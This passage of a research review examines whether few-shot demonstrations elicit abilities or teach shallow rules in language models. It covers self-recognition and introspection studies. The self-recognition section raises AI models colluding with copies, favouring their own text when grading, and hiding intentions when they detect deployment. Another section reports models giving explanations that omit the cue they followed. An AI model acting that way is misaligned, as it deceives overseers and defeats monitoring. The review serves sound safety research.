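Models often say that a three-legged peacock has two legs, because peacocks normally do. In the same study, with 16 correct demonstrations, the 235-billion-parameter model gained 27.2 points on images that broke such expectations and only 2.9 on ordinary ones. If the demonstrations had taught only the answer format, the two gains should have been similar.

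Such gains might also come from the longer prompt itself, or any set of solved visual questions might make a model attend more closely to the image. To test these explanations, Wang and colleagues gave the 32-billion-parameter model different sets of 16 demonstrations before asking it to count animals' legs.

| Demonstrations before the leg-counting questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 32.1% |
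| Counting animals' legs | 54.4% |
| Counting flat shapes | 43.5% |
| Counting animals' legs, with blank images | 28.4% |
| Naming animals' colours | 34.6% |
| Naming the colours of flat shapes | 20.2% |
| Naming the shapes of traffic signs | 25.2% |

Adding blank images to make the prompt equally long did not help. Demonstrations of other tasks improved performance by 2.5 points at best and usually lowered it. Examples of counting flat shapes gave about half the benefit of examples of counting legs, which suggests that the leg examples helped partly by conveying a general instruction to count what is there.

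The demonstrations also revealed that odd numbers of legs were common in this test, which a model could have used to guess better. But when the researchers hid the legs in the test image, accuracy with 16 demonstrations fell from 54.4% to 24.3%, so most of the correct answers depended on the image.

This looks like elicitation, and other results in the study support that reading. Demonstrations did not reliably help the models count between 8 and 16 plain shapes, which was hard for them. But the models could also learn a rule that the prompt left out. In one set of questions, they had to name the colour of "the target shape" without being told that the target was always the circle. With 16 demonstrations, the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 52.5% to 84.5%. It could already detect circles and colours, and it learned from the examples how to combine them. A recognition benchmark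 may have the same problem, since a model can combine features it already detects into a new rule.

### Four ways to spoil a demonstration

*Watch and Learn* (Shabtay, Yehudai and colleagues, October 2026) used tasks whose rule a model could not easily guess. In one, the model had to work out which arithmetic operation linked the numbers in an image to the answer. Every task used the same instruction, which was only to look at the demonstrations and answer the final question.

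They tested Qwen3-VL-8B as released and after further training on MIME, their set of visual puzzles for teaching models to infer rules from example images. They then corrupted the demonstrations in four ways. The table shows accuracy with four demonstrations, calculated from the drops they report.

| Demonstrations | As released | After training on MIME |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 66.6% | 88.6% |
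| Answers shuffled | 35.7% | 36.3% |
| Images shuffled | 36.1% | 36.6% |
| Removed | 32.4% | 25.7% |
| Replaced by examples of a different rule | 16.4% | 10.0% |

Shuffling the answers and shuffling the images lowered accuracy by similar amounts, as expected, since both break up the pairs while leaving the same material in the prompt. The comparison with no demonstrations is more useful. Correct demonstrations raised the released model's accuracy by 34.2 points, and shuffling the answers removed 30.9 of those points, so about nine-tenths of the benefit came from the pairing. In Min and colleagues' earlier experiments, most of the benefit remained when the labels were random.

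The newer model may be better at using the pairing, but the choice of tasks probably explains much of the difference. A model can classify film reviews without learning anything from the labels, but it can't know in advance which arithmetic operation a test's author has chosen. How much a model uses the pairing depends on what other information it has. On two of the tasks, replacing a specific instruction with the general one lowered the released model's accuracy from 78.3% to 44.8%, so it had been getting much of the rule from the specific instruction.

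Models did worse with examples of a different rule than with no examples. They evidently learned the rule in the examples and used it where it did not apply. The effect was stronger after training on MIME, because a model that learns better from examples is also easier to mislead with them.

Even one bad example can make a model worse at inferring a rule. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) gave four text models, of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, tasks that they could not do better than chance without demonstrations. In one task, the model had to infer an arithmetic operation from solved problems. Changing the operation in a single demonstration lowered accuracy by 16 points on average and by up to 58, and accuracy still fell when the prompt also contained seven correct examples.

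When the bad example turned a right answer into a wrong one, 81% of Qwen3-4B's errors and 71% of Llama-3.2-3B's matched the answer the wrong operation would have given. Jiao and colleagues also trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a label from a model's activations, and could detect both the correct and the incorrect operation in the middle layers. The models seem to have kept both rules available until late in the computation and then sometimes used the wrong one.

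This problem is more worrying when a recognition benchmark tests an unfamiliar property. Training text contains many film reviews and opinions about films, but far less about whether a sentence matches one of a particular model's internal states. A model asked about such a property is likely to rely more on the example pairs, which makes it more likely to adopt any rule that fits them.

### When two rules fit

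Shuffling the labels can show that a model uses the pairing of inputs and labels, but not which rule it learns from that pairing. Identifying the rule requires demonstrations that fit more than one rule, and test items on which those rules give different answers. Si and colleagues used both to test two versions of GPT-3, the base model davinci and the instruction-tuned text-davinci-002. They gave each model sixteen demonstrations with the labels "0" and "1".

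They measured a model's preference for a rule h by its h-accuracy, the share of the test items on which the model's answer matches the one that h gives:

h-accuracy = (number of items where the model's answer = h's answer) / (number of items)

Every test item was a cue-conflict item with two possible answers, so the accuracies for the two rules always add up to 1. For example, a model whose answers match sentiment on 1,080 of 1,200 reviews has an accuracy of 0.9 for the sentiment rule and 0.1 for the punctuation rule. An accuracy of 0.5 for each rule would mean the model had no overall preference.

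An ordinary test score can hide such preferences almost completely. Suppose a share c of the items are cue-conflict items, and the model gets all the others right. Its score is then 1 − c(1 − h), where h is its accuracy for the intended rule on the conflict items. With c = 0.04, a model that follows the intended rule on 90% of the conflict items scores 99.6%, while one that follows the cue on 90% of them still scores 96.4%.

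Both versions of GPT-3 classified reviews by sentiment much more often than by features such as length or the presence of the word "food". This supports few-shot testing, because the models tended to use the meaningful rule without being told to. On tasks with pairs of sentences, however, the base model usually used shallow features. To judge whether one sentence followed from another, for example, it tended to go by whether they had words in common. The instruction-tuned model more often used the intended rule. On toxic comments, neither model used one rule clearly more often than the other.

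Si and colleagues then tried to steer the models towards the feature that the dataset's creators had not intended. The table gives the share of answers that followed this feature, averaged over features and datasets.

| Prompt | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Both rules fit, labels "0" and "1" | 46.9% | 30.5% |
| Label words that name the feature | 62.5% | 54.9% |
| An instruction to use the feature | 44.5% | 54.7% |
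| An explanation after each example | 61.2% | 64.3% |
| Some examples that fit only this feature | 65.5% | 51.6% |

An instruction had no effect on the base model but helped the instruction-tuned model considerably. Even with examples that ruled out the usual rule, the instruction-tuned model used the requested feature only about half the time. When the choice was between sentiment and a feature such as punctuation, it kept using sentiment despite instructions and examples to the contrary.

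These are old models, and newer ones may be easier to steer. Still, the results suggest that models don't always follow the most superficial cue, and that adding a few examples that break the link between the cue and the property doesn't guarantee that they will follow the right rule. In the sarcasm test, a capable model might well favour sarcasm over punctuation because people often ask about sarcasm. There is less reason to expect the same preference for a property that people seldom ask about.

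### Ten correct examples of the wrong lesson

Adding more examples does not always solve the problem, even when all of them are correct, as a task called hindsight neglect shows. An anonymous entrant submitted the task to the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest for tasks on which larger language models do worse. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) describe the results in *Inverse Scaling*.

Each item describes a bet that somebody took and how it turned out. The model has to say whether taking the bet was the right decision. The answer depends on the bet's expected value, which is the average result if the person took it many times. This equals the sum of the possible gains and losses, each multiplied by its probability. One prompt begins with the first two bets below, continues with eight more demonstrations, and ends with the third bet as the question.

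| Bet | Expected value | What happened | Right decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91% chance of losing $900, 9% chance of winning $5 | −$818.55 | Lost $900 | No |
| 30% chance of losing $5, 70% chance of winning $250 | +$173.50 | Won $250 | Yes |
| 94% chance of losing $50, 6% chance of winning $5 | −$46.70 | Won $5 | No |

The last bet has an expected value of 0.94 × (−50) + 0.06 × 5 = −47 + 0.30 = −46.70, so it was a bad bet that happened to win. But in all ten demonstrations the good bets won and the bad bets lost, so "say yes if the person won money" fits them as well as the intended rule does. In every test item the two rules give opposite answers. A model that uses expected value should get everything right, a model that goes by the outcome should get everything wrong, and one that guesses should get half right.

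The smallest models scored about 50%. Scores fell below that as models grew, which guessing alone would not explain. The larger models had become good enough to learn a pattern from the demonstrations, but they learned the wrong one. Human answers, by contrast, matched the official ones on every item in a sample.

Some larger models then recovered. Google's PaLM models got worse with size at first and then much better, and GPT-4 did well. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports the same kind of recovery on six of the contest's eleven tasks. GPT-4 could already handle these bets in 2023, so current models should find them easy. The recovery is weaker evidence that large models can overcome misleading examples in general. A model that has already learned about expected value can apply it whatever the outcomes in the prompt. If the task had tested an unfamiliar property, the model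 might have had no such prior learning to use.

Another winning entry, repetitive algebra, had the opposite fault. The prompt contained nine solved equations with the answer 39, then one with the answer 35, then a question whose answer was 39. Some models did worse at larger sizes, apparently because they copied the most recent answer. GPT-4 was almost always right, but copying the most common answer would also have produced a perfect score, so the task by itself can't show that a model solved the equation.

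### Explanations that leave out the cue

Asking a model how it reached its answer may not reveal the rule it used. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) arranged the multiple-choice options in the demonstrations so that the correct answer was always A. Models then leaned towards A on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote explanations that supported the answer without mentioning the pattern.

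Anthropic ran a related experiment in 2025 on two reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. The researchers put a hint in the question, sometimes correct and sometimes incorrect, and checked whether the models acknowledged using it. They, too, reported that the written reasoning was not always faithful.

A model's explanation of its answer is poor evidence of which rule it followed. After reading examples of sarcasm in the prompt, a model could say "yes" because of an exclamation mark and then explain its answer with a sensible paragraph about irony. The problem is worse when the property is one of the model's own internal states, because the answer and the explanation are then both self-reports, and the same cue could have shaped both.

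### Training models to resist cues

Another approach is consistency training, which teaches a model to give the same answer whether or not a cue is present. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) compares four ways of doing this. The first trains the model on the answers it gave without the cue. The second makes its activations with the cue resemble those without it, and the third does the same for its attention. The fourth uses rewards to make the model give the answer the cue suggests about as often with the cue as without it.

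In this study, "cue" has a narrower meaning than usual and refers to text that points to an answer without giving valid evidence, such as "I believe the answer is B". Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B answered multiple-choice questions. All four methods made the models less likely to follow a wrong hint of the kind used in training. On Gemma, two of the methods removed at least three-quarters of the hint's effect.

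But correct hints lost their influence too. Gupta and colleagues took questions that the models got wrong without help and added a hint naming either the right answer or a different wrong one. Before training, the models followed each kind of hint on more than half of these questions, and afterwards they followed both much less often. Depending on the method, the drop for correct hints was between 2 points smaller and 7 points larger than the drop for wrong hints. The models had learned to discount the hints and showed little sign that they could tell which ones were correct.

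This makes sense because a model can satisfy each of the four training objectives by ignoring the hint altogether, and the hint was wrong in 80% of the training questions. When the researchers changed one method's training answers to take account of whether the hint was right, the change mostly weakened the whole effect, including the model's resistance to wrong hints.

The resistance also depended on where the hint was. During training, it always came before the question. When the researchers moved it to the end of the prompt, two of the methods removed less than a tenth of the models' tendency to follow wrong hints. Training also had less effect on other kinds of cue, including demonstrations with wrong answers, than on the trained hint, and one method barely changed Llama's response to them. The attention components that carried hints to the answer still did so. Resetting these components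 to the values they had without the cue corrected 60% to 91% of the errors that cues still caused after training.

Gupta and colleagues tested only two small models that answered with a single letter, and only 14 of the 27 outcomes they scored matched their written predictions. There is stronger evidence that the methods made models follow correct hints less often. The researchers predicted this effect for every method before the main experiments, and it occurred in both models in every training run.

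Showing that a model has stopped following one misleading cue would not be enough for a recognition benchmark. Demonstrations also contain legitimate information about what the test's author means by the property, and a model that discounted them all would lose that information too. Some training methods may avoid this loss. Gupta and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which the hints were right half the time and models were rewarded for correct answers rather than for ignoring the hint. Those models kept their performance when the hint was right.

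## Do models recognise their own writing, or match it to a sample in the prompt?

Self-recognition is the ability to tell one's own writing from that of others. It matters for AI safety because people use language models to grade and monitor other models, and a model that recognised its own text, or a copy's, could favour that text or collude with the copy. *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8B-Instruct* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) adds that self-recognition might help a model work out whether it is in training or in real use, and so when to hide its intentions.

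### The "who" and "groups" questions

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AwarenessBench*, test self-recognition with a prompt that contains a sample of the model's own writing. They adapted the task from a dataset that Laine and colleagues published in 2024. First they give the model the opening 128 characters of a text by a human author and ask it to continue. They pair its continuation with the human one. Later they show the model such a pair, with the authors labelled only "ENTITY 1" and "ENTITY 2", and ask one of two questions:

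- The "who" question asks which of the two entities is the model itself.
- The "groups" question adds a second pair by the same two authors and asks which entity wrote which text.

Suppose Entity 1 writes in clipped phrases without capitals, and Entity 2 writes in full, polite sentences. If the second pair has one text of each kind, even a person or a different language model could answer "groups" by comparing styles, so answering doesn't require a model to know that it is one of the authors. The labelled pair works as a demonstration, since it shows texts with their correct answers.

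Comparing styles doesn't help with "who". The model can detect that the two texts differ, but the prompt has no information about which author is the model, so it can only guess unless it has some knowledge of itself.

That knowledge could still be fairly limited. A model that knows it is an AI, and roughly how AI writing differs from human writing, could pick the more AI-like text without knowing anything about its own style. Ackerman and Panickssery similarly distinguish "true" self-recognition, which requires knowledge of one's own style, from merely being able to tell two sets of texts apart.

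Li and colleagues define self-recognition as the ability to "associate one's own behavioral outputs with oneself". Only "who" tests this directly, but they give each model a single self-recognition score, its accuracy on the whole task, and compare it with a chance level of 50%. If there are equally many questions of each kind, this score is

score = (accuracy on "who" + accuracy on "groups") / 2

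A model that matches styles perfectly but has no self-knowledge would score (50% + 100%) / 2 = 75% on average. So R, the best score possible without the ability under test, is 75% here, even though chance is 50%. The invented numbers below show what a reader can miss by looking only at the average.

| Invented model | "Who" | "Groups" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises its own writing fairly often | 70% | 70% | 70% |
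| Compares styles but can't identify itself | 50% | 90% | 70% |
| Compares styles but takes the human's text for its own | 10% | 90% | 50% |

The first two models get the same score, although only one shows any self-recognition. The third tells the two authors apart very well but is usually wrong about which one it is, even though its score looks like guessing. Reporting the two accuracies separately would show this.

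The human comparison has a similar problem. Three people who tried the self-recognition task in a pilot got everything right, so Li and colleagues gave humans a fixed score of 100%. If the participants saw the same items as the models, they had written neither text, and a perfect score would show only that they could tell a person's writing from a machine's.

### Asking without a sample

Several studies leave out the labelled pair, so every question becomes a "who" question. In *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024) based their test on the security questions that banks use. They asked ten models to write questions whose answers would help them recognise themselves. All the models then answered the questions without being told their purpose. Finally, each model had to pick its own answer from two, three or five answers to the same question. The researchers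 varied the order of the answers and removed any that named a model or its maker.

Some models picked their own answers more often than chance, but others much less often. Claude 3 Opus chose its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, while GPT-3.5 chose its own over Claude 3 Opus's only about 30% of the time. A model that couldn't tell the answers apart would score 50%, so GPT-3.5 evidently could, but it usually took Claude 3 Opus's answer for its own.

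Davidson and colleagues conclude that the models were picking the answer they considered best. Suppose two models both choose the stronger model's answer as their own with probability q. The stronger model then scores q, the weaker scores 1 − q, and their average is 50% whatever the value of q. A researcher who tested only the stronger model could easily interpret a high score as self-recognition. When Davidson and colleagues asked the models which answer they preferred, without mentioning authorship, the overall pattern stayed the same.

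On a few questions, some models did identify their own answers more than 90% of the time. The answers to these questions often had an obvious giveaway, such as a stock opening, a refusal or unusual formatting.

Ackerman and Panickssery looked for such giveaways with one small chat model, Llama3-8B-Instruct. They showed it two texts, one of which it had written, and asked which was its own. At first it did well, both against humans and, on most datasets, against other models. But its texts were usually longer than the human ones, and it was using length as a cue. When the researchers trimmed all the texts to the same length, it mostly lost the ability to tell its own writing from that of other chat models. It could still tell its writing from human writing, though usually less well than before.

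They also showed the model one text at a time and asked whether it had written that text. They counted a success whenever "yes" was more probable after the model's own text than after the human-written one, so a general tendency to say "yes" could not raise the score. The table compares the chat model with its base model, which has had no chat training.

| Source of the texts | Chat model | Base model |
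|---|---|---|
| Highlights of CNN and Daily Mail articles | 57.2% | 50.0% |
| One-sentence summaries of BBC articles | 61.0% | 50.3% |
| Tasks based on Wikipedia articles | 52.3% | 49.5% |
| Continuations of various human texts | 65.8% | 48.5% |

The chat model scores slightly above chance on all but the Wikipedia tasks. Ackerman and Panickssery argue that it learned what its own writing is like during chat training, which would explain why the base model fails. When the base model had to choose between two texts, its choices also depended on their length, but on two of the datasets it attributed the longer text to the other author. The third invented model makes the same kind of mistake.

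The researchers suggest that length may not have been a confound for the chat model, because a model that knows it writes long summaries knows something about its own writing. That seems right if the claim is that the model knows something about its output, but it is much weaker support for the claim that the model can tell its own text from that of similar models, since those write long summaries too.

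### Ten models and ten names

Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, got poor results from larger models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Ten models each wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and another 100 of about 500 words. Every model then judged all the texts in two ways, saying whether it had written each one and choosing the author from a list of the ten models.

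A tenth of the texts were a model's own, so always answering "no" to the first question would have been right 90% of the time. The models' average accuracy was 82.1% on the short texts and 72.3% on the long ones. Because a model could get high accuracy without recognising anything, Bai and colleagues also calculated F1 scores. None reached 0.3, and a model that claimed every text as its own would have scored 0.18.

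The models did no better when they chose the author from the list, and were right 10% to 11% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. On the long texts, 97.7% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, although those models had written only 40% of the texts. Most models never named themselves, but GPT-4.1 always named itself, so it was right about all of its own texts and wrong about all the others.

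To test whether the models lacked information about who the author might be, the researchers told them that one of the ten models had written the text. The main results stayed the same. Unlike the labelled pair in AwarenessBench, this hint contained no information about how any of the candidates write.

A model might find a text familiar and still give the wrong answer, so these results don't show that the models had no information about their own writing. Choosing a name from a list also requires a model to know its own name and to believe that the other candidates exist. In one case, GPT-5 ruled itself out because it thought that GPT-5 had not been released. In another, it leaned towards "no" on the yes-or-no question because it thought it unwise to claim authorship without being certain.

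*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct can do much better than the models in earlier work, telling its own writing from that of humans and other models with very high accuracy, even from a sentence or two.

### Quality as a stand-in for authorship

St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, tried to explain why the earlier studies disagree. They tested 21 models on summaries, conversations, answers to safety-related questions and computer code. In some tests the model had to pick its own text from a pair, and in others it had to say whether a single text was its own. They put no examples in the prompts, because a model given examples might answer partly by continuing their pattern.

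Accuracy was usually higher with two texts than with one, and it also depended on the kind of text. These differences partly explain the conflicting results, but the researchers also found that models tended to claim the better text as their own, which confounded every version of the test.

To measure this, they used Elo ratings from Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. A higher rating means that people prefer the model's answers more often. Let d be the rating of the model taking the test minus the rating of the model that wrote the other text. When the model saw two texts in a single message from the user, the line that best fitted the results was approximately

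accuracy = 0.60 + 0.15 × (d / 100)

This predicts 75% accuracy against a model rated 100 points lower and 45% against one rated 100 points higher. So a model could appear to recognise its own writing well or score below chance, depending only on the opponent.

The researchers also asked models which of the two texts was better. A model's tendency to prefer its own text closely predicted its self-recognition accuracy, with R² (the share of variation in one measure that the other accounts for) between 0.61 and 0.89, depending on the kind of text. The link was weaker with single texts, with R² between 0.04 and 0.75.

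Quality doesn't seem to fully explain the results, because the line gives 60% accuracy when the two models have equal ratings. The researchers estimated this figure separately for each model, and it was above 50% for 21 of the 23 configurations they could rate (some models took the test both with and without written reasoning). It was 78% for Qwen 3.0 80B, 72% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 44% for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. But when models saw single texts presented as their own earlier replies, every estimate was within five points of chance.

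The remaining accuracy could come from self-recognition, but the model might also prefer its own way of writing. Two texts with equal ratings aren't necessarily equally good, and the model being tested may not rate them equally. St. Amand and colleagues also didn't control for length, which mattered a lot for Llama3-8B-Instruct.

The researchers also trained models to recognise their own writing, and these models came to prefer it. They then trained GPT-OSS 20B to identify text by Qwen 3.0 30B as its own. When it later ranked answers from several models, it placed Qwen's an average of 1.14 places higher than before. Identifying a text as its own can therefore increase a model's preference for it, so a correlation between the two doesn't prove that judgements of quality come first.

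Without examples in the prompt, a model can't match a text to a labelled sample, but it can still guess who wrote the text from its quality.

### A signal in the activations

Even if a model answers questions about authorship poorly, its activations may contain better information about who wrote a text. In *LLM Self-Recognition*, Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) asked four small models to summarise BBC news articles in one or two sentences. They then fed each model its own summaries and human-written ones, averaged the activations across each summary, and trained a probe to tell the two apart.

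They measured the probe's performance by AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen model summary a higher score than a randomly chosen human one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Without the article in the prompt, AUROC was at least 0.98 for all four models. A simpler method did no better than chance, or worse. It used perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to the model:

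perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁))

Here T is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the text, and p is the probability the model assigns to each token given the ones before it.

The models' summaries were longer than the human ones, so the researchers ran a stricter test in which they put all the text in lower case, removed the punctuation and kept only the 10% of pairs closest in length. The probe's accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point. Probes trained on one kind of news also worked on others. These results suggest that formatting, length and topic cannot explain much of the signal.

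The signal is less clearly about the model's own authorship. A probe that detected own authorship should reject summaries by other models. But the probe trained on Llama-3.1-8B's activations classified texts with 98.0% accuracy when the machine summaries were Llama's own and 98.7% when they came from Ministral-3-8B, a model from another company. It had apparently learned to tell machine writing from human writing. The probe for Ministral was more selective, with 99.9% accuracy on Ministral's own summaries and 77–81% on those of the three Llama models, so part of its signal may be specific to Ministral.

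The probe also learned from thousands of labelled summaries. This resembles a large-scale version of the "groups" question, except that the labelled samples are in the probe's training data instead of the prompt. Ardoin and colleagues therefore show that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it when asked who wrote a text. Ackerman and Panickssery found a case where a model didn't use the information it had. Llama3-8B-Instruct gave its own texts much lower perplexity than human ones, and relying on this difference would usually have made its judgements of authorship more accurate, but its answers showed little sign that it did so.

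They took texts that the model had judged correctly and computed the average difference between its activations for its own texts and for human ones. Adding this difference to the activations at a middle layer, or subtracting it, made the model claim or deny writing nearly any text, whoever the author was. The model therefore has an internal representation connected with claiming authorship, but experimenters being able to trigger the claim doesn't show that the model makes it accurately.

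*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) offers evidence that is more specific to a model's own writing, because it compares models with one another. Chat models were more certain about what would come next when they read their own text than when they read another model's. This was still true when the researchers told all the models to write as a pirate or as a scientist, so it doesn't depend on the usual chatbot style. In a related study, Tran (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, found that 13 of 25 models represented their own messages in a conversation differently from other messages. That is a different task from recognising an unlabelled text, and both results concern how a model processes its writing and not whether it can report having written it. (Reports of internal states raise further problems, which the next section takes up.)

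### Attributing text to other authors

The value of a sample is easier to see in authorship attribution, the task of working out which of several people wrote a text, because the model has no self-knowledge to draw on. *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution* (Habib, Adewumi and colleagues, 2026) gave three open models blog posts and asked them to choose the author. In the first version, the prompt listed the candidates only by anonymous labels.

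| Number of candidates | Chance | Mixtral | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33.3% | 30.0% | 43.3% | 30.0% |
| 5 | 20.0% | 22.0% | 28.0% | 16.0% |
| 10 | 10.0% | 12.0% | 12.0% | 6.0% |
| 15 | 6.7% | 3.3% | 8.0% | 7.3% |

The scores are close to chance, as expected. An anonymous label contains no information about how a blogger writes, so even a perfect judge of style would have to guess.

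In the second version, the prompt included one writing sample for each of ten authors. Habib and colleagues call both versions zero-shot because they did no training and showed the model no solved attribution problems. But each sample was labelled with its author, which pairs an input with its answer, so this report counts the second version as one-shot for each author. Prompts described as zero-shot in a paper may still contain labelled samples.

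Qwen benefited most from the samples, with accuracy between 13% and 43% depending on the authors and the wording of the prompt. Gemma scored between 7% and 27%, and Mixtral between 7% and 23%. When the researchers replaced the samples with short descriptions of each author's style, the best score fell to 33%.

The researchers also tested a method in which no language model chooses the author. It turns each text into 768 numbers that represent features of style, such as simple language or a negative tone, and picks the author whose sample has the most similar numbers. This method was right 37% of the time. A more elaborate version was right 57% of the time, but that figure is probably too high because the researchers chose its settings after seeing how well different ones worked. Matching a text to a labelled sample evidently requires no other knowledge of the author.

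The two versions of the test used different sets of authors, and Habib and colleagues warn that scores from the two are not directly comparable. The choice of authors matters a great deal. With the same prompt wording, Qwen scored 13% on the ten most frequent bloggers and 40% on another ten. Each score also comes from only 30 predictions, so a single answer changes it by more than three percentage points. Comparing the scores with the 10% expected from guessing is safer. Qwen's best result was 13 correct out of 30, where guessing would give about three, which is hard to put down to luck. Many of Mixtral's scores were between two and five correct and could easily be guesses.

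## Do models read their own internal states, or learn the labels from the examples?

A model can use a labelled writing sample to answer questions about authorship without any self-knowledge. Labelled examples raise the same doubt about models' reports of their internal states. The dispute began in May 2025, when Li, Xiong and colleagues reported in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* that models can learn to report some of their own activations.

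Li and colleagues adapted their method from neurofeedback, in which a person watches a live signal computed from their brain activity and tries to change it. For example, participants may try to enlarge a circle on a screen without knowing how their brain activity sets its size. Li and colleagues instead put the signal in the prompt, as labels on sentences.

### From activations to labels

The sentences came from ETHICS, a dataset of short first-person descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour, such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried". To label a sentence, the researchers took four steps:

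1. They ran the sentence through the model and recorded the activations at one layer for each token.
2. They averaged these over the tokens, which gave a single list of numbers, h.
3. They multiplied each number in h by the matching number in a fixed list, w, and added up the results: a = w · h.
4. They gave the sentence the label 1 if a was at or above the median for the dataset, and 0 if it was below.

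Real models have thousands of numbers per layer, but suppose h has only three, 0.6, −0.2 and 1.1, and w is 0.5, 1.0 and 0.4. Then a = 0.30 − 0.20 + 0.44 = 0.54. If the median is 0.40, the label is 1 because a is above it.

The list w is a direction in the space of possible activations, and it determines what the label measures. Li and colleagues chose directions in two ways. They trained a probe to tell acceptable behaviour from unacceptable behaviour and used the probe's direction. They also used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. This second method uses no human labels, and most of the components have no obvious meaning.

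The model then read labelled sentences as demonstrations and had to label a new one. In the instructions, Li and colleagues described the label as a score of "the activation of your brain". Llama-3.1-8B improved with more demonstrations. It did best on labels from the morality probe, less well on those from the early principal components and worst on those from the later ones. Li and colleagues concluded that models can monitor some of their internal activity, but far from all of it.

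### Labels that the sentence gives away

The demonstrations make it easy to notice that most sentences with one of the morality probe's labels describe decent behaviour and most with the other describe bad behaviour. This weakens the labels as evidence that a model reads its own activations, because it could predict many of them from the sentences alone. If the labels agreed with ordinary moral judgement on 85% of sentences, a model that sorted sentences by morality would score 85%. R, the score to beat, would then be 85% rather than 50%.

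In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) looked for such cues in both kinds of label. For the principal components, they tested whether a classifier could predict the label from the input alone. A language model looks up a fixed list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token before its first layer does any processing. Singh and colleagues averaged the embeddings in each sentence and trained a simple linear classifier to predict the label from the average. They trained it on 100, 200, 300 or 400 labelled sentences and compared it with Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B after the same number of demonstrations.

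The classifiers, a form of prompt-only baseline, usually did as well as the language models or better. They had no information about word order or what the later layers had computed, so a learner can reach the models' scores without access to those layers. The classifiers did use embeddings from the model being tested, so they weren't fully independent of it, and plain word counts would have made a stricter test. Equal scores also don't show how the language models arrived at their answers, but they remove the reason for crediting the models with self-monitoring, since the models' scores no longer exceed R.

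### The data-processing argument

Singh and colleagues support their case with a result from information theory. The mutual information between two things, I(A; B), is the number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Two equally common labels have one bit of uncertainty, and a guess that is right 80% of the time for each label reduces it by about 0.28 bits.

In these experiments, the sentence x produces the activations h, and the activations produce the label y. The data-processing inequality says that no step in such a chain can add information about where the chain started:

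I(x; y) ≤ I(x; h) ≤ H(x)

Here H(x) is the total information in the sentence. A model's activations can't contain any fact about the sentence that the sentence lacks, but they can reflect how this particular model handles it, which depends on the model's weights. A learner that sees only x can get at most I(x; y) bits about the label. If I(x; y) is large, the learner can score highly without access to activations. Singh and colleagues therefore require a test of self-monitoring to use labels for which I(x; y) is low and I(h; y) is high.

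No ordinary model could meet this requirement if it is taken literally. Once the weights are fixed, the sentence determines the activations and the activations determine the label, so I(x; y) and I(h; y) are equal. Anyone with a copy of the model could compute every label from the text. The requirement makes sense only if it concerns an observer who has the text but not the model, which is how Singh and colleagues explain it in words. Whether a label is hidden from such an observer depends partly on how much the observer can learn from the available examples, and an inequality can't determine that.

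### Permuted labels

To break the link between the probe-based labels and morality, Singh and colleagues shuffled the moral labels among the training sentences before training the probe. A probe can usually fit even random labels when it has more activations than training sentences, so this still yields a definite but arbitrary direction. They used that direction to label new sentences, then showed the labelled sentences to the models as demonstrations.

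Accuracy fell close to the majority-class baseline, the score for always giving the more common label. Singh and colleagues had split the scores into two clusters, so the two labels were not necessarily equally common. They infer that the earlier success could have come entirely from learning what the sentences had in common, such as their moral content.

The result undermines the original evidence, but it doesn't show that the models can't read their own activations. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 activations per token at each layer, and the models had at most 499 demonstrations. Even a learner with access to every activation might fail to find one arbitrary direction from that many examples.

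A rough calculation shows how hard the task could be. Imagine that the activations vary equally in all d directions, and that a learner adds up the activations of the sentences labelled 1 and subtracts those of the sentences labelled 0. After n examples, the angle φ between its estimate and the true direction is given approximately by

cos φ = 1 / √(1 + πd / 2n)

Its expected accuracy on balanced labels is 1 − φ/180°. With d = 4,096 and n = 499, φ is about 74° and the accuracy is about 59%. With 100 examples, the accuracy is 54%. So a learner with perfect access would also score only a little above chance. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, which could make the arbitrary target easier or harder to find than calculated here.

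Singh and colleagues do not report a classifier trained on the full activations and the permuted labels, with the same number of examples as the model. If such a classifier also failed, the model's failure would not be evidence about whether it can access its internal states. If the classifier succeeded, the model would be failing to use information that its activations contain. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on the full activations for their own targets, and it did much better than the language models.

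The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Li and colleagues say they don't claim their method reveals abilities beyond those in ordinary in-context learning. They see its advantage as precision, because the experimenter chooses exactly which internal quantity the labels track. Singh and colleagues don't rule out introspection in language models. The two sides still disagree about whether accurate labelling should count as monitoring when the text alone would be enough to produce it.

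### Belief dominance

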